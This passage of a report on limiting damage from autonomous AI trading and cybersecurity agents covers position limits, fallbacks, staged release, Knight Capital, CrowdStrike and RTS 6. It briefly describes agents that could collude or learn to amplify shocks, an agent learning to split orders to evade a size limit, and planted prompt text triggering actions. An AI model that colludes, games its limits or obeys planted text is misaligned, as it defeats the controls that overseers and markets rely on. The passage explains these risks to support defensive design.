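In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in June, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She acknowledged that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but said this could change quickly. According to Breeden, the Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The work can also examine whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need a way to halt trading if faulty models cause a crash.

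Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, is also concerned about deliberate exploitation. He warned in November that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). In an earlier speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he said neural networks could learn the value of "actively amplifying an external shock" (Reuters, 2024). The danger is similar to the one in the Wharton simulations, while Breeden's concern is closer to the loop of cautious selling.

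Neither official claims that such agents are already destabilising markets. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the fund study, attributes 60–70% of share trading in major markets to algorithms based on machine learning, but this estimate, like the Indian exchange's figures, probably counts algorithms of every kind. Limited use of learned agents makes a crisis caused by them less likely today, but it also gives regulators little real behaviour on which to test their simulations.

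### Shared failures in security

No comparable collective failure seems to have been documented yet among security agents built on the same language model. The closest precedent involves ordinary software and dates from July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Breeden cites the crash as an example of the disruption updates can cause, and wants authorities to treat simultaneous trouble at many firms as more likely than they have so far.

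Some indirect evidence suggests that language models would share blind spots. Ross and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Suppose a company uses two detectors that each miss 10% of intrusions. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. An attacker can exploit shared blind spots by testing a technique against one copy of a widely used defender and then using it on every network that runs the same defender.

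## Limits, fallbacks and staged release

Better training and models make an agent act badly less often. Engineers can also limit the damage when it does act badly. They put checks between the agent and the market or network, in separate software that the agent can't change.

### One order and one command

Suppose a trading agent asks to buy 5,000 shares at $40.30 when the last trade was at $40.00, and a cybersecurity agent asks to isolate a file server by cutting off its network traffic. Each request has to pass several checks before it takes effect.

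The software first checks the data behind the request. It rejects a trading agent's order if the latest price is more than, say, two seconds old, or if a second data feed shows a very different price. For a cybersecurity agent's request, it confirms that the alert is recent and that the server's address matches the company's inventory. These checks catch broken data but not false data that looks normal.

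Hard limits apply next, whatever the agent predicts. The order, for 5,000 shares, is worth $201,500, below the maximum of $250,000. Its price is 0.75% above the last trade, within the 2% the software permits (a price collar). But the agent's position limit is 30,000 shares, and it already holds 22,000 and has open orders to buy another 4,000. The new order could therefore take it to 31,000, so the software should reject it. A check that ignored the open orders would count only 27,000 and let it pass. If the agent then splits the purchase into five orders of 1,000, the first four fit within the position limit and the fifth doesn't. A limit only on the size of single orders would let all five through, and an agent that is still learning could discover by trial and error that splitting orders gets around it.

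The defender's hard limits might let it isolate at most three machines an hour and prevent it from acting automatically against the machines that handle logins and backups. The cap stops a burst of false alarms from shutting down the company. But an intruder who knows about the cap can set off alarms on three unimportant machines and then attack a fourth.

A detector like the autoencoders in Qin and colleagues' trading agent can test whether the situation is familiar. In an unfamiliar market, the software could cut the position limit from 30,000 shares to 10,000 instead of switching the agent off. An agent holding 22,000 shares could then only sell.

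Actions that are costly or hard to undo go to a person. Suppose the alert on the file server has a 30% chance of being real, and isolating the server on a false alert costs $40,000. Acting at once costs 0.7 × $40,000 = $28,000 on average. If an analyst answers within ten minutes and always judges correctly, and the delay costs $20,000 when the intruder is real, asking costs 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000 on average. At night, the answer might take an hour and the delay might cost $120,000, which would raise the average cost of asking to $36,000 and make acting at once the better choice. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers. One compromise is to block only the server's connections to the internet until somebody answers. The number of requests also matters, because an analyst who approves fifty a shift, nearly all of them routine, may stop reading them.

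Whatever the outcome, the software logs the request, the data behind it, the version of the policy, the result of each check and the name of anyone who approved it. For a language-model agent, the log must also include the full prompt and everything its tools returned, because without them nobody can work out later whether planted text caused the action.

Rollback works much better for cybersecurity agents than for trading agents. An operator can reconnect a server in seconds, although the staff don't get back the time they lost. An operator can cancel an order only until it trades, and after that, they can only offset it with another trade at the current price.

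### When the fallback does the harm

If the agent keeps failing its checks, a fallback takes over. The simplest one for a trading agent is a kill switch, which cancels all its open orders. This stops the agent from trading but leaves it with whatever it already holds, so a designer may want the fallback to sell those holdings too.

Suppose the agent holds 30,000 shares when the price is $40.00, and the fallback sells them all at once. In a normal market, buyers will take 10,000 shares at each cent below $40.00, but in a stressed market they will take only 2,000 at each ten-cent step.

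| | Normal market | Stressed market |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price received | $39.97 | $38.50 |
| Average price received | $39.98 | $39.20 |
| Cost compared with $40.00 | $600 | $24,000 |

The same sale costs forty times as much in the stressed market, where the fallback is most likely to run. If the share moves by 4% on a typical day of the crisis, the gain or loss from waiting an hour has a standard deviation of about $19,000. The certain cost of selling at once is therefore larger than the usual loss from waiting an hour. Selling at once also pushes the price down by almost 4%, which may trigger other agents' selling rules. Selling gradually would probably be cheaper, but it leaves the firm exposed if the bad news continues.

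A defender's fallback could be to isolate every suspicious machine. If one of them handles logins, this can lock out the whole company, including the people responding to the intruder. On the Swedish cyber range, false alerts made such reactions harmful. A fallback that stops automatic actions and calls an analyst may therefore be safer. But an intruder who can trigger it, for example by flooding the sensors, then faces no automatic response until the analyst arrives.

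A fallback needs its own tests, under the conditions that would trigger it. A trading firm can replay the thinnest order books in its records with half the buyers removed. A security team can isolate the real server during a maintenance window and check that staff can still reach the tool that reconnects it.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Two well-documented failures show how such layers break down in practice. Both involved ordinary software, with no learned agent.

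Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function used a counter to track when an order was complete, and in 2005 Knight moved the counter without retesting the function. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched on the old function. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked.

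When the market opened on 1 August, the flag switched on the old function on that server. The function had no working counter, so it kept sending orders that the market had already filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight lost an average of $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The loss by then might have been lower, because losses probably sped up over time. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there too.

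Knight had several controls that might have helped.

| Control | Why it did not stop the loss |
|---|---|
| Price cap 9.5% away from the best market price | Did not cover these orders, which arrived before the opening |
| $2 million position limit on the account that received the trades | Had no automatic link to order entry |
| Position monitor | Sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged in heavy trading |
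| 97 automatic emails before the opening | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| Copying the new code to a few servers a day | The programme that used the code began only on 1 August |
| Rollback | Spread the fault to seven more servers |

The position limit was the biggest missed opportunity. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit that blocked orders would have stopped the router within a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so a limit that tight might have interrupted normal business, but even a $500 million limit would have stopped the router in under three and a half minutes. Comparing the orders entering and leaving the router would have been simpler still, because 212 incoming orders produced 4 million trades, or about 19,000 trades per order.

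Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff tried to repair the router while it was trading. The previous October, one of Knight's trading desks had generated quotes from test data left over from a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

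CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows on customers' machines and looks for patterns of activity that indicate an attack, which the company updates often. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of pattern had 21 fields, but the software on the machines supplied only 20 values. The earlier patterns accepted anything in the 21st field, so the missing value did no harm. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released the first pattern that looked for something specific there, and machines crashed when they tried to read a value that didn't exist. The company describes these patterns as separate from its AI models.

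CrowdStrike's tests relied on the same faulty assumption, that 21 values would be available. The program that validated new patterns was built on it, and the 12 automated test cases also accepted anything in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) adds that the company released the update partly because four earlier patterns of this type had worked.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had sent more than 8 million Windows machines into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but didn't repair the others. It took until 29 July, ten days after the release, to bring about 99% of the Windows installations back online.

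If the update had gone to one machine in a thousand first, it would have crashed about 8,000 machines instead of 8 million. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters. It had not done this for patterns, which are meant to respond quickly to new attacks. It now sends each pattern to a small group of machines and then to larger groups, pausing after each step to collect data and roll back if necessary. It also lets customers choose when and where to install updates. The drawback is that the other machines don't have a new pattern while the first group is testing it.

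### What the rules require

The United States already had a rule to prevent failures like Knight's. Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must manage these financial controls themselves, even when a customer generates the orders. They must also review the controls every year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

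The rule sets no thresholds, so much depends on how seriously the broker takes the review. Knight's staff assessed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied. But the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

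The EU's standards are more detailed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. These are its main requirements for limiting damage.

| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before releasing an algorithm | Limit its positions, the number of instruments and trading venues, and the price, value and number of its orders |
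| Before each order | Apply price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and limits on the number of messages |
| During trading | Generate alerts within five seconds, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee re-enables it |
| In an emergency | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| When shutting down | Avoid disorderly trading, and have a plan for managing the remaining positions |
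| Every year | Test the shutdown arrangements, and test the systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |

At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-second delay would have cost about $850,000. RTS 6 also requires a firm to know which algorithm sent each order. Knight's staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions in the affected account were coming from.

The non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) explains how the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) expects national regulators to apply these standards. It follows a joint review with those regulators, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that firms' pre-trade controls differed widely and were not always robust. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override alone or evade by splitting an order, from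 soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. It recommends that traders have to make some effort to dismiss a soft block, such as entering the order again. ESMA also expects a check that Knight's router lacked, in which firms add up the small orders that an algorithm generates from a large one and compare the total with the original.

ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of signals from reinforcement learning and generative AI when they set their limits. It says firms should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change. If a daily update raised an agent's average order size by 0.5%, the size would more than triple in 250 trading days. A firm would see this growth if it compared each version with the last one that passed a full test, instead of with the previous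 day's.

These rules apply to an agent even when a trader has to authorise its orders, because ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if an algorithm determines an order's price, size or timing. The rules don't cover a language-model agent that only points out opportunities, as long as no algorithm carries out the trades.

Exchanges also limit trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires EU trading venues to have mechanisms for managing volatility and policies for suspending a member's access and cancelling trades, and to require members to run their own kill switches. The best-known mechanism is the circuit breaker, which halts trading after a large price move. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, though neither halt applies late in the day. At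 20%, they close until the next day. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening, and one preceded the recovery in the 2010 Flash Crash. But circuit breakers protect the market more than the firm. Knight was buying some shares and selling others, so a halt based on an index would probably not have stopped it.

Automated security response seems to have no official rules as specific as these. The closest guidance is probably the voluntary 2024 Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its examples of containing an incident include both software that acts automatically and responders who choose the action themselves, but it doesn't specify how many machines the software may isolate or which ones need a person's approval. Security teams could borrow some of RTS 6, including its limit on repeated executions, which would need little change. The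 defender would stop after three isolations until a named employee switched it back on.

### Shadow running and gradual release

A new policy can start in shadow mode, where it receives live data and logs its decisions without anyone carrying them out. This is an easy way to count false alarms. On the cyber range, a few hours in shadow mode without an attacker would have shown how many healthy machines the plain learned defender selected for shutdown.

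Shadow mode can't show how the environment responds to the agent. It doesn't reveal which of a market maker's quotes would have traded, or whether better-informed traders would have exploited the worst ones. It also doesn't carry out a security agent's decision to remove an intruder, so the intruder stays and the agent's later decisions concern a situation it would have prevented.

The next step is to give the agent real control over a small part of the job. How long this should last depends on how often the fault appears. CrowdStrike's faulty pattern crashed a machine the next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine activity, so a trial on a handful of machines would probably have exposed it quickly. But if a defender wrongly isolates one machine in a thousand each day, and these errors are independent, a 95% chance of observing at least one takes about 3,000 machine-days, e.g. 300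 machines for ten days. Ten days in the middle of a month would still not show how the defender reacts to the unusual traffic of a payroll run.

A trading agent can start with 1% of its intended capital. This limits the loss, but trades this small don't show the market impact of trading at full size, and profit is too noisy to guide the decision to add capital. Rejected orders, the share of quotes that trade, and the gap between expected and actual positions are informative within days.

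There is little direct evidence on how much staged release reduces losses. The case for it rests mainly on failures such as Knight's and CrowdStrike's, where the step that would have helped is easy to see in hindsight. Neither company's record includes a comparison of similar releases with and without staging. The closest experiment is Fernández-Barrios and colleagues' small check of retrained intrusion detectors, and the check helped only when the new model was at a clear disadvantage. A longer or larger trial might do better, but how much better is uncertain.

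### When to retrain or retire an agent

An operator should also decide before release when to retrain or retire the agent, because this is harder to decide calmly during a run of losses. Retraining makes sense when the agent's inputs have moved outside the range covered by its tests and there is enough new data to learn from. If retrained versions no longer beat a simple baseline, it makes sense to retire the agent.

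An alternative is to retire a trading agent once its drawdown reaches a set limit. The table shows the average time to reach that limit for a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and for one with no edge. These averages assume independent, normally distributed returns and a constant amount at risk.

| Annual volatility | Drawdown limit | Sharpe ratio of 1 | No edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
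| 10% | 20% | 25 years | 4 years |
| 20% | 20% | 2.2 years | 1 year |

At 10% volatility, the tighter limit retires a worthless strategy after a year, but it also retires a good one after little more than two. The looser limit almost never retires a good strategy by mistake, but a worthless one runs for four years before reaching it. A drawdown limit is therefore more useful for capping losses than for testing whether an agent still works.

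### Limits fitted to past conditions

Like every control in this section, the drawdown limit is also tuned to particular conditions and can become unsuitable when they change. An operator who chose the 20% limit when volatility was 10% expected a good strategy to last 25 years before reaching it. If volatility doubles and the Sharpe ratio stays at 1, the strategy is as good as before, but the same limit retires it after 2.2 years on average.

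Price collars have the same problem. Suppose a firm blocks orders more than 4% away from the previous day's close, for a share whose daily moves have a standard deviation of 1%. Under a normal distribution, the closing price moves that far on about one day in 16,000, so nearly every order the collar blocks is a mistake. If the standard deviation rises to 4%, the price closes outside the collar on about a third of days, and the collar blocks legitimate orders. A market maker would have to stop quoting during a crisis, and others with similar collars would stop at the same time. The RTS 6 stress test is also based on past volumes, so after six quiet months, twice the highest volume may be well below the volume on a single day of panic.

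RTS 6 requires firms to adjust market and credit limits for changes in prices and liquidity, and ESMA considers it good practice to measure the impact of orders during the day and update the controls accordingly. But a limit that adapts to the market loosens when volatility rises. A collar set at four standard deviations, for example, widens to 16% in the crisis and lets through an order mispriced by 15%. An opponent may also widen a limit deliberately, like the intruder who slowly raised the level of traffic that a detector classified as normal. A sensible compromise is to let the warning thresholds adapt but keep a fixed ceiling above them that only the risk staff can raise.

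ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers. A high count suggests that a limit is too tight or that an agent is misbehaving. A count of zero is harder to interpret. The limit may be well placed, it may be far too loose, or, like Knight's $2 million limit, it may not be connected to anything. Firms can distinguish these cases by sending deliberately faulty orders through a copy of the system, at least for the kinds of fault they think to test.
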